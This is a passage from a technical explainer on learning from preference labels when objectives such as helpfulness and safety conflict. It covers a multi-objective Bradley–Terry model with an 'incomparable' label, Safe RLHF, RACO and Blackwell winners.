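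So γ determines whether the model predicts a clear preference when the objectives conflict but the choice is easy. If the judge's utilities matched the scores for the senator's home address request, the model would predict a clear preference for the refusal at γ = 0.236, but at γ = 0.5 incomparability would be about seven times as probable as that preference.

With two objectives, any γ between 0 and 0.707 satisfies both the four requirements and the condition on dominance. With three, the range narrows to between 0.306 and 0.612, and with four or more, no value works. This is because the spread measures how much the differences vary in size, regardless of whether their signs differ. With four objectives, an option that is better by x on three and worse by x on the fourth has S/2 = x and D = 1.73x, so incomparability wins only if γ is above 0.577. An option that is better by x on one objective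 and equal on the rest has S/2 = 0.5x and D = 0.87x, so the preference wins only if γ is below 0.577. Since γ can't be both above and below 0.577, a developer with four objectives must give up one of the two conditions.

Even within the range, the model can favour a dominant option only weakly unless its lead is large. At γ = 0.5, if one option leads by c on one of two objectives and ties on the other, preference for it scores 0.5c and incomparability scores 0.35c. The lead has to reach about 20 before preference is 19 times as probable as incomparability. Real judges may find such pairs the easiest, for example when two answers differ only in that one has a clearer layout.

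Earlier statistical models also gave each option several scores. Drago and colleagues cite a 2005 model by David Causeur and François Husson that gives each option a two-dimensional worth, and later models that use vectors to represent cycles. None of these models has a label for incomparability or a link to dominance.

### Ties and discarding under this model

The model lets us check the two shortcuts from the previous sections against a judge whose objectives conflict. We leave out the "equally good" label and set γ to 0.5 and b to 0. The table shows the judge's labels for three pairs in which the first option leads by 2 in aggregate utility. It also shows the margin a developer would learn for each pair from a very large number of labels, using three ways of handling the incomparable ones: discarding them, counting each as half a win for both options, or treating them as ties in Davidson's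 model, with its constant set so that equal options tie half the time.

| Differences | First better | Second better | Incomparable | Discarded | Half-wins | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 2.00 | 1.31 | 2.62 |
| (2, 0) | 53.2% | 7.2% | 39.7% | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| (5, −3) | 13.6% | 1.8% | 84.6% | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Discarding the cases where the judge declines to rank a pair recovers the aggregate utility exactly, because the odds between the two preference labels are e^(S/2) to e^(−S/2), or e^S, however often the judge declines. Recording those cases as ties instead gives a margin that shrinks as the conflict grows, even though the aggregate lead S stays the same. Rescaling all the scores cannot fix this, because each pair needs a different correction.

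Half-wins can reverse a ranking. Suppose a developer compares two options only with a common reference option. The first beats the reference by 1 on both objectives, for an aggregate lead of 2. The second beats it by 5.5 on one objective and trails by 3 on the other, for an aggregate lead of 2.5. The learned scores are 1.31 for the first and 0.27 for the second, so the option with the higher aggregate utility scores far lower.

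This result makes discarding look better than the evidence warrants, because the result follows from the form of the model. Raising the incomparability score lowers the probabilities of both preference labels by the same proportion, which is Luce's choice axiom again. A judge with a threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model, would not behave this way, and neither would annotators who report one kind of preference more readily than the other.

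Discarding also leaves fewer labels. Of 100 judgements on the pair (5, −3), about 15 remain, compared with 76 for (1, 1). For differences of (25, −23), which also sum to 2, the judge would rank the options about once in 7.6 million attempts. The aggregate utility is then recoverable in theory, but in practice there are almost no labels to learn it from.

Discarding the incomparable pairs loses the information about conflict in every case. Afterwards, the three rows of the table are identical. Bianconi saw this in a simulation that fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the choices of a judge with several objectives, leaving out the incomparable pairs. As expected, the single score was close to an average of the objectives. It could guide an agent towards a compromise, but nobody could tell from it which options involved a sacrifice.

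### What the labels identify

Drago and colleagues work out how much of the vector utility a developer could learn with unlimited labels and a perfect fit, assuming that each utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the dataset is varied enough. With k features, the dataset needs at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences (325 for 25 features) and at least two comparisons that differ in size but not in direction. Without those two comparisons, a judge who refuses often because b is high looks like one whose objectives conflict.

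The aggregate utility is identified for any number of objectives. It adds the objectives' utilities with equal weight, which is less arbitrary than it sounds because the scale of each utility already reflects the importance of its objective.

The individual objectives are harder to recover. With two objectives, the labels determine them except for their names and one scale factor, which is unknown because only the product of γ and D enters the probabilities. For example, a judge with γ = 0.5 who sees differences of (2, 0) gives every label with the same probability as a judge with γ = 0.25 who sees differences of (3, −1), even though the first is a case of dominance and the second is a conflict. We therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether a judge refuses because the objectives clash sharply or because she is reluctant to accept even mild trade-offs.

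The paper's solution is to fix γ at a value no lower than the judge's true one, which makes the learned objectives more alike than the real ones. The judge with weights from 0.5 to 2 has a true γ of 0.236. If the developer fixes it at 0.707, the top of the range, the gap between the learned utilities is a third of the gap between the real ones. One learned utility is ⅔ helpfulness plus ⅓ safety, and the other is ⅓ helpfulness plus ⅔ safety, which are her two extreme weightings. These utilities agree exactly when she has a preference, as in the representation of incomplete preferences by a set of utilities, but they are not helpfulness and safety.

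With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well, even if γ is known. The model depends only on the sum and spread of the utility differences, and rotating those differences around the direction in which all objectives are equal changes neither. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a sum of 3 and a spread of 2.45, although the first describes an option that is better on one objective and equal on the others, and the second describes one that is worse on one objective and better on two. A rotation that turns one into the other for this pair also changes every other pair to match, so further comparisons can't tell the two sets of utilities apart. Drago and colleagues conjecture that this is a limit of four labels in general, not just of their model.

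### From vector utility to trained behaviour

A vector utility does not determine what an agent should do, so the usual next step is to choose a weight for each objective, add up the weighted utilities, and train a policy to maximise the total. Repeating this with different weights gives a range of policies, each *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. If the learned utilities are wrong, the policies may not be Pareto optimal for the judge's real objectives.

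The labels identify the aggregate utility, so equal weights always give the right policies. For any number of objectives, weights close enough to equal also give Pareto-optimal policies.

With two objectives, every weighting of the learned utilities corresponds to some weighting of the real ones, provided the developer has not set γ too low. If γ is exactly right, the method recovers every policy that is best for some weighting. If γ is too high, it recovers only the middle of the range. A weight w on a learned utility corresponds to a real weight of

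½ + c × (w − ½)

where c is the true γ divided by the fixed one. In the example, c is ⅓, so the policies on offer are those for which helpfulness gets between one third and two thirds of the total weight. Drago and colleagues present the missing part of the front as a limitation. It can also be an advantage, since the missing policies are the ones that are best only under exchange rates this judge rejects.

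Setting γ too low is more dangerous. If c is 2, putting all the weight on one learned utility gives one objective a real weight of 1.5 and the other −0.5. The agent would then gain from making an answer less safe.

With three objectives, the guarantee is weaker. In the worst case, when the fixed γ equals its true value and all the weight is on one learned utility, another policy may improve on the trained one in every objective at once, but by no more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. This shortfall disappears when the fixed γ is at least twice the true value, though that again narrows the set of policies. For more than three objectives, the paper describes the guarantees for unequal weights as vacuous.

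The developer still has to choose the weights. Choosing the aggregate utility, the only part that the labels always identify, brings back the original problem. A⁺ has an aggregate utility of 4.5 and B has 4. If a developer trains a chatbot on that sum with the earlier penalty of 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the ideal model gives A⁺ about 148 times as often as B, although the judge does not rank them. Keeping the fourth label helps only if a later step uses it, for example to offer users several policies or to flag answers that involve a trade-off.

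### How many labels and how many objectives

Drago and colleagues give an upper limit on the error when learning from a finite dataset, measured as the KL divergence between the true probabilities of the labels and the learned ones. If the algorithm finds the best fit to the data, this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The limit grows in proportion to the number of features and to the number of objectives raised to the power 1.5. When the judge does not follow the model, the limit increases by the error of the best approximation the model allows.

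Because the loss is not convex, the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. The upper bound on its error then has an extra term proportional to the share of pairs that the judge calls incomparable, and more data does not reduce this term. In a problem with two objectives, 25 features, γ = 0.5 and a fifth of the pairs incomparable, the term is at least 1.41 under the paper's assumptions. Assigning equal probability to all four labels never gives an error above log 4, or 1.39, so for a problem of this size the theorem does not guarantee that a local solution beats guessing. The bound is for the worst case, and there is no proof that actual errors come near it. For two objectives, the extra term vanishes if the developer can run the search through all the convex problems.

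The guarantees also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are. The authors consider this reasonable because whoever designs the system can decide which criteria matter and tell the judge. A developer who doesn't know the number could fit a model for each of several candidates and keep the model that best predicts held-out labels.

Finding the smallest number of utilities that can represent a set of comparisons is the NP-hard problem from the 2025 paper by Drago and colleagues. Even approximating that number is hard, since under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee many fewer utilities than one per option.

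The same paper describes a fast method that does not try to find the minimum number of utilities. It covers the options with as few chains as possible, where each option in a chain is preferred to the one before it, and builds one complete ranking for each chain. Each option's vector lists its positions in these rankings. The vectors represent the preferences correctly but can be far longer than necessary. If no two of 100 options are comparable, the method uses 100 utilities, although two are enough because a ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair.

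A learner could compare policies using the judge's labels directly, without utilities. According to Bianconi, however, the 2025 paper conjectures that checking whether a policy is optimal under those comparisons is NP-hard. Utilities avoid this difficulty but introduce a bias, because they assign a size to each preference when the judge said only which option is better.

### Tests with simulated judges

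The 2026 paper includes one illustration, set in a *GridWorld*, where an agent moves one step at a time around a five-by-five grid of cells, starting in the bottom-left corner. One objective rewards time in the bottom-right corner, another rewards time near the top row, and a third penalises cells next to two obstacles. Each trajectory has only 20 steps, so spending more of them in the bottom-right corner leaves fewer for the top, and the objectives conflict on many pairs of trajectories.

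A program labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories in place of a human judge, drawing each label from the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model with γ = 0.5, t = 1 and b = 0. The learner was given γ and the number of objectives, and had to estimate each cell's value on each objective. It trained on 3,200 of the labelled pairs, and the rest were used for testing and for deciding when to stop training. The results are averages over ten runs of the whole procedure, with each learned objective matched to the real one it most resembled.

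With two objectives and no obstacles, the learner recovered the target almost exactly and learned that value falls from the top row to the bottom. With three objectives, the learned maps mixed the objectives together, as the theory predicts. Part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the maps for the other two objectives, and the map for the top row also showed a reward at the target.

Bianconi's thesis reports more experiments, also with programs as judges, and compares three models. Model A is a forerunner of the published model. Model B has a separate score for each way the objectives can disagree, so it needs two scores for two objectives and 1,022 for ten. Model C drops some of the requirements to make the loss convex.

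The comparison shows a drawback of convexity. Model C always drifted towards giving every objective the same utility, so it learned one score and treated incomparability as a tie. In a small test with two objectives and three features, Bianconi compared the learned label probabilities with the judge's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. When the judge followed model A or B, the divergence was below 0.01 for both of those models, but 0.08 and 0.13 for model C.

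Bianconi then used a similar GridWorld with 300 random trajectories and had the judge label all 44,850 pairs. Despite the theory, different starting points led to almost equally good solutions. The *F1 score*, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds, was 0.93 out of 1 for model A and 0.90 for model B. Bianconi suggests that the loss behaves almost like a convex one when incomparable pairs are a small share of the data.

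Smaller datasets gave much worse results. The F1 score of model B was 0.31 with 500 labelled pairs, 0.28 with 1,000, 0.61 with 2,000 and 0.68 with 5,000. Thousands of pairs is a lot for a world with 25 cells and three objectives, although the comparisons came from random behaviour and choosing pairs better might reduce the number needed.

These results came from L-BFGS, which uses the whole dataset at every step. When Bianconi switched to Adam with small batches, which is closer to how developers train large reward models, training was about ten times faster, but the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for model A and from 0.90 to 0.76 for model B. The thesis tried only one setting, with 150 passes through the data, so the drop may reflect too little training rather than the shape of the loss.

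Another set of tests replaced some of the judge's labels with random wrong ones. Model B's F1 score was about 0.71 with 10% of the labels wrong and 0.64 with 20% wrong. The effect of small error rates is unclear, because the score was lower with 0.1% of the labels wrong (0.74) than with 1% wrong (0.78). Errors this rare can hardly explain the gap between these scores and 0.90.

None of these experiments can show whether people behave as the model assumes. In the 2026 illustration, the judge and the learner used the same formula, so the learner could fail only through lack of data, poor optimisation or the ambiguities that the theory describes. A human judge might refuse to choose because the question is unclear, use "incomparable" and "equally good" interchangeably, or become less willing to choose as she tires. Her refusals might also depend on which objectives conflict, whereas the model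 treats all conflicts with the same spread alike. The researchers did not train an agent on the learned utilities in either GridWorld, so the guarantees about policies are also untested.

The obvious remedy is to fit the model to human labels, but Bianconi knew of no public dataset in any field that records which pairs people found incomparable.

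## Asking about each objective separately

A developer can do without an "incomparable" label by asking about each objective separately. The sleeping-pill judge cannot say whether A or B is better overall, but she can say that A is more helpful and that B is safer. She can also answer both questions for A⁺ and B. Between A⁺ and A, she finds A⁺ more helpful and the two equally safe, which is a real tie. She can therefore provide all six labels for the three pairs.

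The developer then fits a separate score for each objective. This avoids two difficulties of inferring several utilities from one overall label. The form names the objectives, so nobody has to work out which learned utility is helpfulness. Each fit is also an ordinary single-score problem, so "incomparable" labels no longer prevent the loss from being convex.

But these labels don't show how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. The margins on helpfulness and safety reflect only how reliably judges find one answer more helpful or safer. Separate questions therefore identify the individual objectives but not the aggregate utility. In the four-label model of Drago and colleagues, the labels always identify the aggregate utility, though not always the individual objectives.

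### A target for several criteria

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gave an early formal account of the approach. In its opening example, one driving policy is tuned for comfort and another for speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one overall. Under standard theory, a random mixture of the two wins as often as its parts do on average, so it can never beat both. Yet a majority in the example prefers the mixture to either policy, because it does acceptably on both criteria. Nobody could predict that preference from the overall comparison of the two policies.

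For each criterion, their solution needs the share of people who prefer each option to each of the others. The developer also specifies a *target set*, the combinations of shares that would be acceptable. One target set might require at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another at least 30% on each and 90% in total. The *Blackwell winner*, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mixture of options whose largest distance from the target set, when compared with any other option, is smallest.

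Suppose all judges agree that A⁺ is more helpful than B and that B is safer, and the developer wants at least 50% on both objectives. No mixture achieves this. If distance means the largest shortfall, the best choice is to give A⁺ and B half the time each, with a largest shortfall of 25 percentage points. If the developer lowers the helpfulness requirement to 25%, the best choice is to give A⁺ a quarter of the time and B the rest. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce any weighted average of the criteria, but that some targets have a winner that is not the unique winner under any weighting.

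They tested the idea on five simulated driving policies. Fifty people compared all ten pairs of policies overall and on five criteria, such as speed and collision risk. Policy C won the overall comparisons and came first under each of nine weightings of the criteria. The team fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and these produced two mixtures of policies, R1 and R2. R2 used policy E 65% of the time and policy C 31% of the time. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred R2 to policy C (p = 0.03), but 71% preferred policy C to R1. The evidence for the method is therefore modest, since one of its two mixtures clearly lost and success depended on the target set. How to choose a good target set automatically remained an open question.

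### Safe RLHF and its successors

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers separate questions about language models' answers, using the annotation scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023). The workers first marked whether each answer posed a risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. One would expect this gap if some of the disagreement about the overall preference came from people weighing the objectives differently.

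The helpfulness labels trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness labels trained a *cost model*, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. Training also pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so zero has a meaning here that it lacks in a Bradley–Terry score.

Further training maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below. After three rounds, crowdworkers flagged 2.45% of answers to the test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Helpfulness also improved. The team also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the objectives as well as adjusting λ during training.

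A limit on the average allows a few dangerous answers if enough others are very safe. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit but relaxed this because it is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate models and also requires the trained model to meet its safety constraint with high probability.

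Other successors change how the labels enter training. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, swaps the labels wherever annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so safety takes absolute priority in those pairs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer.

Training a model on one objective can improve or worsen its performance on the other. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained only for helpfulness beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), however, the starting model gave harmless answers 46.73% of the time, and training only on helpfulness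 lowered this to 30.00%. Training only on safety instead raised it to 90.38% but cut the win rate on helpfulness from 50.00% to 35.90%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the training prompts. On prompts that raise only a safety issue, over 30% of the model's answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 did not help. Their method adds a second, legitimate request to such prompts so that one answer can do well on both objectives. SIPO has the same aim but works by generating better answers.

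### Combining gradients that conflict

With separate labels, a developer can also give each objective its own DPO loss and train one language model on all of them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called RACO. Each loss has a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce that loss fastest. When the gradients conflict, the obvious approach of following their weighted average can help one objective but harm another.

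RACO starts from that weighted average and looks for the nearby step that most improves the worst-off objective. A constant c limits how far the step can move from the average. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, and the two gradients have length 1 and are 127 degrees apart. Per unit of step size, the weighted average lowers the quality loss by 0.68 and raises the conciseness loss by 0.28. With c = 0.4, the corrected step lowers the quality loss by 0.51 and leaves the conciseness loss almost unchanged.

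This correction can overshoot and favour the objective that the user cares about less. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for conciseness, a correction of 30% quality and 70% conciseness becomes 0.3 and 0.2, a 60–40 mix in favour of quality. In the experiments, the cap helped most when the weights were very unequal.

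Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is *Pareto-critical*, meaning that no small change in the parameters improves every objective at once to first order. A large change might still improve them all. The proof assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches, and it does not establish how many labels are enough.

The theorem also implies that every point where RACO settles is a critical point of the plain weighted loss. If that loss had a single minimum, RACO and ordinary weighting would both end there. For a fully conflicting pair considered alone, the loss is still minimised at the margin log(v/(1 − v)) from the discussion of SIPO, where v is the weight on the objective that favours the first answer. RACO's advantage must therefore come from stopping before it reaches a critical point, or from reaching a better one than ordinary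 weighting does, since a neural network's loss can have many.

Experiments with 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries do show an advantage for RACO. People had judged which summary in each pair had higher quality, and the shorter one automatically counted as more concise. The two objectives fully conflicted in 60% of pairs. When the objectives were weighted unequally, two competing methods generally improved the favoured objective while worsening the other, whereas RACO improved both. RACO also achieved the best trade-offs across five weightings and two language models.

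The safety results, which used BeaverTails labels, were more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared the answers, using criteria that put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO beat both competitors on all four language models, winning 53% to 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, it won slightly less than half of comparisons in three of eight match-ups. Chen and colleagues explain that when harmlessness has a high weight, RACO gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, a trade that the judging criteria do not reward.

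### Stated and hidden weights

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) give the judge the weights before each comparison. In the example, the judge might be asked which answer is better if helpfulness counts for 70% and safety for 30%. A is then worth 2.4 and B 1.6, so A is better. With the weights reversed, B is better. Putting all the weight on one objective makes the comparison a question about that objective alone. Mu and colleagues prove that these single-objective questions are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including policies that are not best under any weighting.

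Mixed weights add information about how the scales compare, but they are harder for the judge to use, because she has to know what 70% helpfulness means without a table of scores to apply it to. The experiments did not test whether people can do this, because a program with access to the true rewards answered every question. Each round covered 300 pairs under 10 weightings, or 3,000 judgements. The form also used one label for options that are equally good and for those that are hard to judge, which would again confuse ties with incomparability.

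In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) instead assume that the judge applies unstated weights, which an algorithm infers from her choices. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The paper has no experiments. Its proof fits the weights to known differences between the options on each objective, so the algorithm needs those scores as input. To recover a range of weights, it also needs groups of labels that together cover the extremes of that range.

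People may not have stable weights to infer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes ratings that people construct on the spot from whichever criteria stand out. If so, the hidden weights depend partly on the form's wording and on what the annotator noticed first. Stating the weights removes that influence, but the answers then no longer show what the annotator thinks the weights should be.

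### What separate questions cost

Ten options form 45 pairs, so a developer with five criteria has 225 proportions to estimate instead of 45. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Annotation time may grow more slowly, since annotators can read a pair once and answer several questions about it. OGC-DPO reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which objective to ask about for each pair.

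Someone must also name the objectives in advance. If the judge were asked only about factual accuracy and safety, A⁺ and A would tie on both because they differ only in layout, and the judge's one overall preference would go unrecorded. Adding an overall question, as Bhatia and colleagues did, can reveal such omissions. Naming an objective also doesn't define it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models used as judges share no common definition of safety and agree especially poorly on cultural sensitivity.

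Judges may also let their opinion of one objective affect their rating of another, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. If the sleeping-pill judge likes B's caution so much that she also rates B as more helpful, the conflict disappears from the data and B seems to dominate A. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators rated answers that the same model had written for a different question. These answers should have lost marks for relevance but not for fluency, yet the annotators struggled to separate such criteria from overall quality.

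Asking about each objective separately does not guarantee independent judgements. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a project to build open AI models, a language model scored more than six million answers on four aspects, with a separate request for each aspect. The correlations between aspects were 0.838 to 0.916, so the four scores were close to a single measure of quality. Such high correlations don't prove a halo effect, where an overall impression influences every score, because a good answer may really be good in every way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to remove this real overlap in quality from essay scores and found that the result depended heavily on the statistical calibration. The same human raters had halo correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

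Halo effects do not always hide conflict between objectives. In more than half of the BeaverTails pairs that Li and colleagues counted, one answer was labelled more helpful and the other more harmless. More specific questions can also reduce bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people favoured attractive faces less when asked about image fidelity than when asked which image they preferred aesthetically.

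### Who sets the weights

Even perfect labels for each objective do not determine whether a chatbot should give A⁺ or B. Someone has to choose the target set for a Blackwell winner, the cost limit in Safe RLHF, or the weights in RACO. A developer who trains a separate model for each weighting still has to pick a point on the Pareto front.

The result can be very sensitive to the choice of weights. If a developer trains on A⁺ and B with a weighted DPO loss, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness acts like the earlier 60–40 vote. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the ideal model then gives A⁺ 98% of the time, compared with half the time at equal weights. In this example, the split is easier to control with a minimum safety requirement. Maximising helpfulness while requiring an average safety of 2, as before, again gives an even split. Raising the requirement to 2.5 reduces the share of A⁺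 to a quarter, although λ rises only from 1.25 to 1.30.

Asking people how much weight they give each objective may not help much. In the driving study, participants rated how much each of the five criteria mattered to them, and the average weights were all between 0.18 and 0.22. Policy C won under those weights, but two-thirds of the second group preferred R2. Averages can also hide disagreement between people who care most about speed and those who care most about safety.

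Separate questions move the trade-off between objectives from the annotators to the developer, but they also make it a visible choice that people can debate and change. When annotators give one overall label, their unstated weights shape the reward model, and nobody can look them up afterwards. A developer who sets a limit or a weight can publish it, defend it and let others test the results. The policy that Mu and colleagues train takes the weights as an input, so an operator could make a self-driving car more cautious in bad weather without retraining the policy.

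This is a good argument for separate questions, but it depends on the developer disclosing the choice in terms others can interpret. A helpfulness weight of 0.6 means little by itself, because its effect depends on the scales of the scores and on β. The public would learn more from the share of answers that give a full dosing schedule without a warning. Disclosure also doesn't give the judge a ranking she lacks. If a developer chooses A⁺ over B, that is the developer's decision, and the judge's separate labels don't record it as her preference.
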